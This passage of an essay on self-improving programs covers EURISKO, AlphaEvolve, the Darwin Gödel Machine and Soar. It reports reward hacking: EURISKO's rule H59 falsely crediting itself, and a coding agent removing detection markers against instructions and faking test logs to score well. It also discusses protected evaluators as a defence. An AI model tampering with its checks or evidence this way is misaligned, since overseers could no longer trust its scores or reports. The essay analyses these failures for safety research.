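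This was still a long way from a takeoff. Both runs produced two good heuristics, so the learned rules had made the search more efficient but had not helped it find more. EURISKO had also learned them from the same search it then repeated, which made the test easy. A harder test would have been to apply them to a new subject, or to see whether rules learned in the second run improved a third run further. The learned rules also did little about the harmful heuristics. According to Lenat, the only way to keep out the remaining four was to add more rules by hand.

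### What EURISKO could change

EURISKO could edit nearly everything it stored, but the results varied a great deal:

| Part of the program | What EURISKO did with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Defined, combined and altered them | Often useful |
| Heuristics | Specialised, generalised and copied them | A few good ones, many worthless |
| Slots | Split them and defined new ones | Rare but sometimes valuable |
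| Agendas | Split and merged them | Worked as Lenat intended |
| Its own Lisp code | Replaced one function with another | Occasional improvements, many bugs |
| Control loop | Tried to modify it | Always bugs |

The Lisp experiments began with units for 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of EURISKO's own. Two of the Lisp functions were EQ, which checks whether two things are the same object in memory and is fast, and EQUAL, which checks whether they have the same contents. EURISKO found that whenever EQ is true, EQUAL is too. It then replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code to make tests stricter, or EQ with EQUAL to make them looser. Most of the stricter versions were bugs and most of the looser ones were useless, but a few changes improved the program. EURISKO also found a sound programming rule, which was to use EQ instead of EQUAL wherever possible to save time.

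Other experiments went badly. EURISKO worked out the concept of Lisp atoms, the basic symbols of the language, and then overwrote part of what the system stored about them, which wrecked the environment it was running in. Lenat concluded that a large program has thousands of parts "in a kind of unstable equilibrium", so almost any random change breaks it. EURISKO succeeded at programming only when it modified functions that Lenat had broken up into units, as he had done with the heuristics.

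The control loop was also stored in units, so EURISKO could explain what it was doing, detect when it might be in an infinite loop, and correct new heuristics whose quick first check took longer than the full one. It could also make limited changes to how it worked. In one run, it gave the Traveller war game its own agenda, then merged that agenda back into the games agenda days later, when it had run out of things to try. But its attempts to rewrite the control code itself all failed.

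EURISKO's trouble modifying its own control loop may have a simpler explanation than the poor grasp of programming that Lenat blamed. When EURISKO made a bad heuristic, the rest of the program kept running, so it could use other heuristics to find the fault and learn from it. A mistake in the control loop could stop the program from examining the failure at all. To experiment safely with the loop, EURISKO would have needed to test each new version on a separate copy of itself.

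EURISKO also relied on a mostly fixed set of operators for changing and combining units. Lenat was looking for ways to discover new operators, but he did not expect to find them often. After one of the program's heuristics exploited the scoring system, he also made a small part of the code impossible for the program to change.

### Language models as editors

Lenat kept his simple operators and reorganised the code until they worked on it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on ordinary code but edits it far better than Lenat's operators could. It uses large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and code, to change a program directly (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). According to the company's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025), a fast model called Gemini Flash provides a wide range of ideas and the more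 powerful Gemini Pro provides deeper ones.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, describes the procedure:

1. A programmer provides instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that gives each program a score.
2. AlphaEvolve takes programs from its database and sends them to a language model, with a prompt asking for changes.
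3. It compiles the new programs and runs the evaluator on them.
4. It adds the best of the correct programs to the database and starts the next round. It also keeps some variety in the database, for example in the length and complexity of the programs.

In the case of H12, EURISKO replaced AND with OR because the change was logically a generalisation, but it had little information about what the slot was for. A language model can be a better editor because it has learned from many programs that people wrote for a purpose, so the changes it suggests are more likely to suit the purpose of the code. EURISKO's slots also helped with this, but someone had to break the code into small labelled pieces first.

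Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues provide some evidence for this in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). They studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on 16 problems in mathematics and programming. They took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program and gave each one to a model ten more times. Typically, all ten new programs ran and the evaluator accepted them. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but they typically scored about three quarters as high. So these gains did not depend on the model happening to write one particular program. However, the results might be worse for an average prompt, since all 36 had already led to a success.

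The same study found a lot of wasted effort. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The models most often adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. On mathematical problems, Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of a run and used a standard optimisation method to adjust the numbers in them. In 13 of 15 cases, the result did at least as well as the best program from the whole run.

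Two of the four systems do something similar to EURISKO's work on its own rules. GEPA writes lessons in ordinary language and uses them to guide later edits, much as EURISKO wrote rules after H12 failed. EvoX changes its search strategy during a run. But both also kept restoring code they had deleted, so neither ability was enough to stop a search from repeating earlier work.

Google Cloud reports that a scheduling method found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it has helped to produce its own successor. But a 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by only one day, and it does not in itself make the next model better at editing code. Google would have to use the time saved to train a more capable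 model, and the gain would probably be small too.

CodeEvolve, an open-source program that soon followed AlphaEvolve, matched or beat its published results on five of nine problems, according to Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) in *CodeEvolve*. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a method that uses teams of AI agents to improve algorithms for quantum computers, which Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, hope to use for problems in fusion energy and chemistry. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that the agents, which run on Gemini 4, made some operations up to 290 times more efficient. The agents also proved their algorithms correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. EURISKO had no such check and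 could only try out a new rule to see how it performed.

EURISKO was more ambitious than AlphaEvolve in one respect, though. It worked on the heuristics that guided its own search, which was meant to improve the search itself. AlphaEvolve normally improves a program that a user supplies. It can build on good programs from earlier rounds, but the language model that proposes the edits stays the same throughout, so it doesn't get better at programming.

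People also still decide what counts as an improvement. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells users to start with code that already works and to specify the measures AlphaEvolve should use to judge it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator too. This was still the case when Google made the system generally available in July 2026, according to *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available* (Mitchell, 2026).

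Choosing the goal can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules. This was because they discovered some of the constraints on a valid solution only when they saw AlphaEvolve's early results.

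## How EURISKO scored its rules and how one rule cheated

EURISKO had to score most of its results itself, whereas AlphaEvolve's users supply the code that scores its programs. EURISKO kept the scores in slots that its own rules could edit. These scores helped determine what it worked on next, so a wrong one could misdirect the whole search.

### Two scores for one weapon

Lenat printed EURISKO's unit for the energy gun, one of the weapons in the Traveller war game. It contains two scores, each on the scale from 0 to 1000:

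| Slot | What it measures | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | How useful energy guns are on a ship | 500 | 100 |
| MyWorth | How useful the unit has been to EURISKO | 500 | 400 |

The energy gun's Worth score gradually dropped to 100 because of the simulated battles. After dozens of them, it was clear that a fleet could buy enough armour to make its ships immune to energy guns. Almost all ships then carried that much armour, and the ships with energy guns kept losing.

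The MyWorth of energy guns fell because EURISKO had spent some time looking for analogies between them and other weapons, with little result. MyWorth also reflected how compact a unit was, how little computing time it had wasted and how many of the changes to it had been fruitful. A weapon that was useless in combat could therefore have a high MyWorth if studying it led to good ideas about other weapons.

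EURISKO could not determine from a low Worth why energy guns failed. They cannot hit anything at long range, and EURISKO produced a rule that a weapon with this defect is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was a good rule, although range was not the main problem. Worth also depended on the fleets in the simulations, and energy guns might have done better against ships without armour.

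The two kinds of value are hard to separate for a heuristic, because its purpose is to help the program. EURISKO's most general methods, such as generating candidates and testing them, had fairly low Worths because few had ever produced a useful result. Lenat also rewarded rules by hand if he understood and liked them.

### What a high score did

EURISKO edited Worth like any other slot during a run on 29 March 1981, according to a log in SAILDART (1981), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. It was trying to generalise a heuristic called H19 and randomly chose which slots to change. When it chose Worth, it made a copy of H19 and changed the copy's Worth from 150 to 814.

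EURISKO then proposed looking for cases in which the copy applied, as it did for every new unit. These are the priorities of three such tasks:

| New unit | Its Worth | Priority of studying it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of H19 with a garbled description | 150 | 426 |
| Copy of another rule, H5, with a new Worth | 291 | 496 |
| Copy of H19 with a new Worth | 814 | 758 |

Each priority is the average, rounded down, of the unit's Worth and 702, which appears to be the Worth of the rule that proposed these tasks. Changing one number therefore raised the priority by 332 points, although the copy did exactly the same thing as the original.

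The change did little harm because H19 deleted new units that duplicated old ones. It compared only the slots that define a unit, which do not include Worth, so it deleted the copy of itself with the inflated Worth. But this protection depended on a rule that EURISKO could also modify. Lenat (1981) also logged a run five days earlier in which EURISKO changed the Worth of a copy of a rule called H1 from 711 to 535 and did not delete the copy.

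The logs also show how rules got credit. When H1 proposed a task, its code attached the label "CreditTo H1" so that EURISKO could trace any results back to it. Ordinary rules therefore already contained code that wrote their own names into the records.

### H59

H59 was one of the first heuristics EURISKO created, and its Worth quickly reached 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they could not see what was so good about it. They watched it closely and found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

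In Johnson's slightly different version, the rule looked for the concepts with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots. In both versions, the rule did no useful work and received credit for the work of other rules.

H59 raised its Worth indirectly, by falsifying the records that EURISKO used to calculate it. The calculation itself still worked as Lenat had designed it. The energy gun's score was harder to falsify because it depended on which fleets won. H59 could arise without any intent to deceive, because EURISKO made many new rules and favoured those with high scores, so a rule that happened to collect undeserved credit would do well. Ordinary rules already wrote their names into the records, so a small change to one of them may have been enough to produce H59.

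Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent. He could have added a check for false credit, but the rules had access to all of the program's code, including any such check. A rule could have gained Worth by disabling it. He eventually put a small amount of code in a protected layer, which he called a "meta-level", that the rest of EURISKO could not modify.

Lenat does not say exactly what this layer contained. Protecting only the code that calculated Worth would not have stopped H59, because H59 never changed that code. The layer would also have had to control what a rule could write in the records that credited discoveries.

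### The rule that deleted itself

Another strange rule, which arose from what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should eliminate them. The rule was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem.

Lenat's group had already considered that a rule might apply to itself. A project note, SAILDART's *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), gives the example of a rule that destroys any unit requiring too many statistics, which might eventually include the rule itself.

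Lenat says EURISKO was lucky, and the order of deletion mattered. Suppose it had 21 machine-made heuristics, including this rule, and deleted them in random order. On average, it would have lost ten of the other 20 before the rule removed itself. If Lenat had written the same rule by hand, it would not have applied to itself, and EURISKO could have deleted everything it had learned about making discoveries.

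### How a bad score can stop a takeoff

A self-improving program improves whatever its score measures. If it can edit the score or the evidence behind it, doing so may be the easiest way to raise the score, which would then no longer guide the program towards anything useful.

Suppose a program tries 1,000 changes to itself. Ten make it better at its work, and one gives it a perfect score without making it any better. If the program builds its next version on the change with the highest score, it uses the false improvement instead of the ten real ones. The next version is no better at finding improvements, and it may not look for any, since its score is already perfect.

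Such cheating can keep a system from becoming powerful, in addition to the more common worry that a powerful system will pursue the wrong goal. One of Minsky's conditions for rapid self-improvement was that the program could detect when a change had made it better, and H59 is a clear case in which EURISKO could not.

Lenat noticed H59 and dealt with it, so it probably wasn't why EURISKO stalled. But EURISKO needed him to catch the fault and deal with it. In a takeoff lasting days, people would have much less time to notice such faults, so the system would have to catch most of them itself.

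Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed a theoretical solution in 2003. His Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is useful. According to *Goedel Machines*, the program could not replace its utility function, the measure of what it is trying to achieve, with a bogus one that promises large rewards unless it first proved that the replacement was useful according to its present utility function.

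This would protect a good measure, but if the present measure were just the number in the Worth slot, the machine could easily prove that writing 1000 there was useful. Requiring proof is also impractical, since nobody can prove in advance that, for example, a new editing tool will help a language model write better code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite this program, but the language model stays the same. The system repeats these steps:

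1. It selects an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
2. The agent studies logs of its own performance on programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

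A poor agent can stay in the archive and have better descendants later. Scores dipped twice on the way to the best agent.

The main tests were SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in existing Python software, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Each run created 80 new agents, and the SWE-bench run took about two weeks. These are the results for the first agent and for the best one that the system found:

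| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

Much of this improvement was real. When Zhang and colleagues switched the SWE-bench agents to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, although it had not evolved on those tasks. Its useful changes included a more precise editing tool and a procedure for choosing the best of several attempts.

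But the Polyglot results also show that a score can mislead without any cheating. The gain was 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 16.5 on the full set. Some of the apparent improvement probably came from luck or from features that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

In another comparison, only the first agent made modifications, so improved agents could not modify themselves. Progress soon slowed and the results were worse. This suggests that improved agents were better at making further improvements, which Lenat did not show for EURISKO. But the procedure for selecting agents was fixed, and the system could not improve the language model it used for most of its reasoning.

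The agents could not edit their benchmark scores either, but one of them faked a log of software tests. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, the Japanese company that helped to develop the system, describes how the agent wrote text that looked like the output of successful tests without running any. The fake log then became part of the information the agent worked from, so it treated its changes as tested. Sakana AI counts this as cheating, but it looks more like a mistake by the language model. A false belief that the code worked would not by itself help the agent pass the benchmark.

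The second case is much closer to H59. Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to stop agents from inventing tool results. They had the program add special markers to its record of every real tool use. If the same markers appeared in the language model's own text, the model was probably imitating a tool instead of using one. Each agent worked on three programming tasks and was scored up to 2 on whether it avoided such imitations and used tools when it should.

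One agent scored 1.67 through honest improvements. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, by removing the markers despite instructions not to change them. The language model could still invent results, but the check could no longer detect them. Since the system favoured high scores, it would have been more likely to build on the cheating agent than the honest one.

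Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification. Agents cheated more often when they could see the code, but hiding it did not stop the cheating entirely. Like H59, the agent left the scoring code alone and tampered with the evidence. The researchers caught it because they had kept a record of every change to every agent. They suggest that a future system might have an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it, which is close to Lenat's solution from four decades earlier. Since the agent cheated by removing markers, such a part would probably also need evidence that the rest of the system cannot alter.

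A separate evaluator does not always prevent cheating. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reports that another Sakana AI system, which wrote faster code for graphics chips, produced some bogus results by cheating its evaluation. The system was supposed to have made some operations 10 to 100 times faster, but a Twitter user examined some of the code and exposed the problem.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents based on their whole clade, meaning each agent and all its descendants. This makes sense if agents that are good at programming tasks aren't always good at producing better agents. But if a cheating agent passes on its trick, its descendants will score high too.

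Hyperagents, a 2026 system, goes further and lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this has brought gains in several fields. This ability also makes these systems more like EURISKO, whose rules could change how it made new rules. It becomes harder to stop a system from tampering with its score, or with the evidence behind that score, as it can rewrite more of itself.

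## What EURISKO achieved and how much of it was Lenat's work

EURISKO had its best-known success in the war game Traveller, where simulated battles gave it a score that its own rules could not easily fake. In July 1981, Lenat won a tournament in San Mateo, California, with a fleet designed using the program. He won again the following year with a very different fleet. But Lenat worked closely with EURISKO throughout, and the game may have been easy for a computer to exploit.

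### How EURISKO designed a fleet

In the tournament version of the game, Trillion Credit Squadron, each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet. About 200 pages of rules set out the costs and effects of each weapon. Most battles were tactically trivial, according to Lenat, so the designs of the two fleets largely decided who won.

Lenat had never played Traveller or seen anyone play it. He learned the rules and entered 146 concepts by hand, such as Armor, Agility and MesonGun, along with three heuristics for running simulated battles. He also supplied a first fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with moderate armour and one huge gun. The game's designers had calculated that about twenty huge ships would be best, using linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of items when the total cost and benefit are just the sums of each item's.

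From this starting point, EURISKO repeated the following steps:

1. It changed a fleet, for example by altering the number of ships or their weapons, and discarded designs that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle against another fleet, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It looked for differences between the two fleets and wrote several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner.
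4. It checked these rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated more battles between them.
5. It used the surviving rules to guide the next round of changes.

The changes were random at first, but EURISKO soon found that fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. EURISKO then kept all the rules involved, lowered their Worth somewhat, and tried a very different design.

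Johnson reports that it took some 10,000 battles to produce the winning fleet. Lenat put the computing time at 1,300 hours, or about eight minutes per battle. But he created the unit for the energy gun on 4 June 1981, only a month before the tournament, and one computer running twelve hours a night could have done only about 360 hours of work in that month. Lenat sometimes used several computers, and his total, which he published later, may include preparation for the 1982 tournament.

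### The 1981 fleet

Munn, Clark and colleagues, in *HG Starships*, a 1995 email discussion among Traveller players, reproduce a list of the winning fleet:

| Class | Ships | Tons each | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Slow, with heavy armour and many small weapons |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Support ships that could carry extra fuel |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | One large meson gun |
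| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | One large particle accelerator |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Very agile and hard to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Small fighters |

The Eurisko class did nearly all the fighting. *Note to Self* (2025), a post on a wargaming blog, explains that these ships were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap to build. Their main weapons were missiles. Most other players had about twenty lightly armoured ships, each with one huge gun.

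In the first match, EURISKO's fleet lost 50 ships in four exchanges of fire, and its opponent lost 19 out of 20. EURISKO could win despite losing more ships because its fleet was much larger. In the first exchange of a typical battle, according to Lenat, EURISKO lost about 15 ships, or 16% of its fleet, while the opponent lost 5, or 25%. The second exchange therefore began with 81 ships against 15, and the opponent's position kept getting worse.

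The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. Others gave up after one or two exchanges. In the final, Lenat faced another fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships with few large guns. He pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave one tiny, agile ship in the front line and withdraw the rest for repairs. The opponent had nothing that could hit it, so Lenat could restart the battle as often as he liked, and the opponent surrendered.

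EURISKO had found the tiny ship by accident. In one simulation, an otherwise awful fleet could not be completely defeated because its last ship, a small lifeboat, was impossible to hit. EURISKO made such ships part of its strategy and then looked for something that could destroy them. It designed a slow ship with the largest possible guidance computer and one enormous but easily aimed gun. The ship was useless against most enemies, and Lenat never needed it in the tournament.

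Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes in the rules, with little application to real naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. It also put a few nearly useless weapons on each ship. One of the players in Munn and colleagues' account explains that the defender could choose which weapon a hit destroyed, so the useless ones acted as extra armour.

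Another player in that discussion noticed that none of the ships could travel between stars without external fuel tanks. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw and wait 30 days for the fleet to run out of fuel. This tactic might have worked in a longer campaign, but not in a tournament of single battles. The same players doubted that the fleet would do well under the modified rules they used.

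Lenat said the win made EURISKO the top-ranked player in the United States. But *Note to Self* lists three national competitions that year, each with a different winner, and there was no play-off between them.

### The 1982 win

The organisers changed the rules after the first win. Among other things, they banned repairs, which removed most of the value of an unhittable ship. Lenat told Johnson that they had announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament. He said a week would not have been long enough for EURISKO to find a winning design in 1981.

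But some of the heuristics from 1981 still applied. The most general was that the best choice in fleet design was usually close to an extreme but not at it. In 1981, this had led to a fleet of 96 ships when the limit was 100. In 1982, EURISKO used it to design a ship with almost no defence, which had an important role in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were very fast and had no armour. Once again, the opponent in the final resigned without firing a shot.

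The second win is the best evidence that EURISKO could use what it had learned on a somewhat different problem. The experiment in which H13 modified itself had only repeated the same search. But Lenat had also learned about the game, and he reports no comparison with a run that started without the old heuristics. The 1982 fleet is also unavailable to study, as *Note to Self* found only descriptions of it.

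Lenat also had more warning of the new rules than his account to Johnson suggests. Housman (1982) proposed a long list of changes, including a ban on repairs, in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*. A copy of this draft, dated 4 February 1982, was among Lenat's files at Stanford. He may not have known which changes the organisers would adopt, but he had at least five months to think about them.

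By Lenat's account, the organisers then asked him not to return and said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time. He did not enter in 1983.

### Microchips and other subjects

EURISKO's other main success was designing three-dimensional microchips, which have several layers of components. It put together a device from regions of different materials, computed the device's output for each input, and checked whether this matched a known function. It kept devices that improved on known ones, for example by being smaller or using less power.

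At first, EURISKO simulated the movement of electric charges through the materials. It quickly reinvented standard components, including the silicon diode and a common type of transistor. Lenat explains that these components were short expressions in the language his group had created for the task, which gave EURISKO the same advantage that Lisp had given AM in mathematics.

James Gibbons, a Stanford professor who advised the group, decided that this level was too detailed, so they switched to whole conduction paths. Heuristics about symmetry then led EURISKO almost immediately to a device that calculated OR, which is true if at least one input is true, and NAND, which is true unless both inputs are true, at once. The device needed only seven regions of material, and the group used it as the basic component of their later designs.

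About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. The search took ten times as much computing as designing the fleets, or over 10,000 hours, which is more than a year on one machine running continuously. EURISKO also invented a memory cell that, Lenat wrote, would be most efficient on the surface of a Möbius strip. A Möbius strip is a one-sided band with a half twist, which would be a very awkward shape for a chip.

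The group relied on Gibbons to find ways to build what EURISKO designed. Lenat considered the work very successful, but he reported designs and useful heuristics, not finished chips. In 1984, Johnson still regarded Traveller as the program's most profitable success.

The results in other subjects were more modest. In mathematics, EURISKO considered about 1,000 new concepts, and Lenat agreed with it that 200 of them were interesting. But it found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. It learned to apply some general strategies to the board game Go but never played very well. In a simulation of biological evolution, animals improved rapidly when learned heuristics guided their mutations and hardly at all when the mutations were random.

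One small discovery in Lisp programming was useful outside EURISKO. The program tried adding the quicker test EQ to the start of EQUAL, which unexpectedly made EQUAL faster. The speedup revealed a bug in the version of Lisp that Lenat was using, and programmers fixed it immediately.

Lenat thought EURISKO did best in subjects that people had barely explored and that a computer could simulate. Traveller and three-dimensional chips fitted this description best. He admitted that the argument was circular, because he had drawn his criteria from the same successes and failures they were supposed to explain.

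### Lenat's share of the credit

Lenat divided the credit for the Traveller win "about 60/40%" between himself and EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. He did not explain how he arrived at this estimate.

Before the search began, Lenat chose a game that suited the program, turned the game's rules into units and provided a reasonable first fleet. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he weeded out some of the program's heuristics and rewarded others, which would mean about a hundred reviews in 1,300 hours. He also played the matches himself and won the final by explaining a threat.

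Lenat credited EURISKO with all the innovative designs and design rules, and with recognising the importance of most of them. This is plausible, since he didn't know the game and the winning fleet was nothing like the one he had supplied. He also believed that EURISKO would eventually have corrected the faulty rules he removed. If so, removing them only saved time, but with only a month to prepare, EURISKO might have lost without that help.

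But EURISKO also had faults that it might not have corrected by itself, such as H59 falsely crediting itself. A long run without pruning would have shown how often such faults ruined a search, but Lenat published no such run for Traveller. Nobody else could try one for decades because he kept the code private.

Even EURISKO's 40% share of the credit includes more than self-improvement. Part of its success came from simulating thousands of battles, which any program with the same simulator could have done. Only the part that came from its learned heuristics is relevant to whether it could have taken off, and no experiment measured that part separately.

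### Would any computer search have won?

Chris Hallquist (2013), in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, suspected that EURISKO's win owed more to the nature of the game than to the program. Battles depended mostly on fleet design, so a player who could simulate many battles would have a large advantage. He proposed trying to repeat the win with well-known techniques, such as genetic programming, which makes random changes to programs and keeps the best results. If these failed, that would be evidence that EURISKO had something special.

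Others who commented on his post made similar points. One compared Traveller with the board game Risk, whose computer versions made it much easier to notice the advantage of controlling Australia early. Another thought that most players had approached the tournament as a role-playing game, while Lenat was trying to win.

Lenat had argued that there were too many possible designs for a systematic or random search, but a simple program could start with a reasonable ship, change one factor at a time and keep any change that won. With about ten values for each of a ship's 50 factors, there are only 50 × 9 = 450 such changes. At eight minutes per battle, testing each change once in a fleet of identical ships would take about 60 hours, and 10,000 battles would be enough for 22 such rounds.

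This kind of search would probably have discovered the value of smaller, better-armoured ships, because EURISKO found it by gradual adjustment too. It would have been less likely to find the ship for killing lifeboats, which needed several unusual features at once and was useful against only one kind of target. But Lenat won without using that ship.

The best reason to doubt Hallquist's explanation is that the game's designers had also used a computer, and it led them to the wrong fleet. But their failure is weak evidence about programs that simulate battles, because they used linear programming, which probably could not represent many of the loopholes that EURISKO exploited. Linear programming assumes that effects add up smoothly, while a loophole like the one about crew numbers depends on a sudden jump in the rules.

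Other evidence suggests that people could find similar designs without EURISKO. Lenat reported that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet. Housman, who ran some of the tournament play, wrote at the end of that year that armoured "Rocks" with nuclear missiles had been winning tournaments. He also complained that players were buying one each of many kinds of weapon just to absorb damage.

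*Note to Self*, however, describes the fleets of the other two national winners in 1981 as conventional. Housman's account deserves more weight because he was writing at the time, but some of the players he had in mind may have copied Lenat. The runner-up had no chance to copy him, and so is better evidence. If a human player could get that far, ordinary methods could have produced EURISKO's main idea, although EURISKO's version was better.

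Hallquist reported no results, and no one seems to have published a replication of the Traveller win since. Haase's partial reconstruction of AM and EURISKO in the 1980s focused on mathematical discovery. The game's rules and the 1981 fleet are available, so someone could still do the experiment. For a fair comparison, the new program should be limited to about 10,000 battles. A modern computer could simulate far more, but winning that way would show that search can beat the game without showing that EURISKO's heuristics were unnecessary.

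### The recovered source code

Lenat's papers explain the ideas behind EURISKO but leave out much of the detail a programmer would need to rebuild it. He later told people who asked that he had not kept a copy of AM or EURISKO, but copies of both survived on backup tapes from Stanford's AI laboratory. SAILDART has turned those tapes into a digital archive covering 1972 to 1990.

In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer known online as White_Flame describes how the files were found. In November 2023, White_Flame was discussing Lenat's thesis with a friend. The name AM is too short to search for, but the thesis gives the names of AM's files, and a search for those led to Lenat's directory in the archive. Earlier searches had found nothing because a password had protected the directory until Lenat's death that August.

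AM's files were in a clearly marked area, but the EURISKO and Traveller files were mixed with others, and White_Flame spent some weeks sorting and documenting them. Another programmer, known as seveno4, then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the Lisp system that Lenat had used. The published version of Lenat's code comes with instructions, so anyone can now install EURISKO on an ordinary computer and run it.

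The recovered files show that EURISKO was a working program, which some had doubted. Logs from March 1981 record it copying and editing its own heuristics, as Lenat had claimed. The files also contain Housman's draft, which corrects the story that the 1982 rules took Lenat by surprise. But the logs cover only short runs from before Lenat had entered the energy gun into the program, so they do not show what EURISKO contributed to the winning fleet.

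The surviving code may also differ from the version that won. Lenat did the Traveller work on Xerox computers, but the archive holds backups from the laboratory's own system. In 2024, *Eurisko lives*, a discussion on a Traveller forum, reported that the people restoring the program had promised to release the Traveller part later. If that part works, someone could repeat the search without Lenat's nightly pruning and see what fleet EURISKO produces by itself.

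## Other self-improving programs of the 1980s and where they stalled

EURISKO might have stalled because of something peculiar to Lenat's design, in which case a program with a different design could have kept improving. Several researchers tried different designs in the 1980s. Soar turned its own solutions into rules, Cyrano kept extending its vocabulary, and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed stacking one learning program on top of another. R. Michael Perry, a graduate student in Colorado, had a program work on copies of itself and hoped its intelligence would snowball.

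### How Soar learned

Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom had the first version of Soar running in 1982. They wanted a single program that could eventually handle every kind of mental task, "from highly routine to extremely difficult open-ended problems" (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987, *SOAR*). They also wanted it to learn about its own performance, and they named EURISKO among the systems to compare it with.

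Soar stores its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. When the rules don't determine what to do next, which is called an impasse, Soar sets a subgoal of resolving it. Soar works on the subgoal as it would on any other problem and stores the result as a new rule, called a chunk. The next time a similar situation comes up, the chunk supplies the answer immediately.

The eight-puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one gap, makes a good example. This is roughly how Soar learns from it, in the version that Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, describe:

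1. Two tiles could move into the gap, and no rule says which move is better, so Soar sets up a subgoal.
2. It gives a move a positive score if the tile would reach its final position, a negative score if the tile would leave its final position, and zero otherwise. Suppose tile 8 scores positive and tile 2 negative. Soar moves tile 8.
3. It traces the decision back to the facts it depended on, such as where the two tiles were and where they belonged. It ignores anything else it looked at along the way.
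4. It replaces the particular tiles with variables and stores a rule: if one tile would move into place and another would move out of place, prefer the first.

Chunks helped later in the same problem and in related ones. Soar learned in every task it did, including one that reproduced about a quarter of what R1 could do. R1 was an industrial program that configured computers for the manufacturer Digital.

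But a chunk contains only what Soar has already worked out using its existing rules, so it only saves Soar from working out the same thing again. Soar could add rules but not change or delete them, and it could not inspect them, because it stored them as compiled code. Laird and colleagues listed several abilities that Soar still lacked, including creating new representations and recovering from mistakes in what it had learned, both of which EURISKO could do to a small extent.

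### Expensive chunks

Learning could even make Soar slower. Tambe and colleagues ran eight tasks before and after chunking. They counted the actions that Soar's rules carried out and measured how long Soar took to match rules to the situation:

| Task | Rules learned | Actions cut by a factor of | Time per action multiplied by | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10.3 |
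| Water jugs | 11 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
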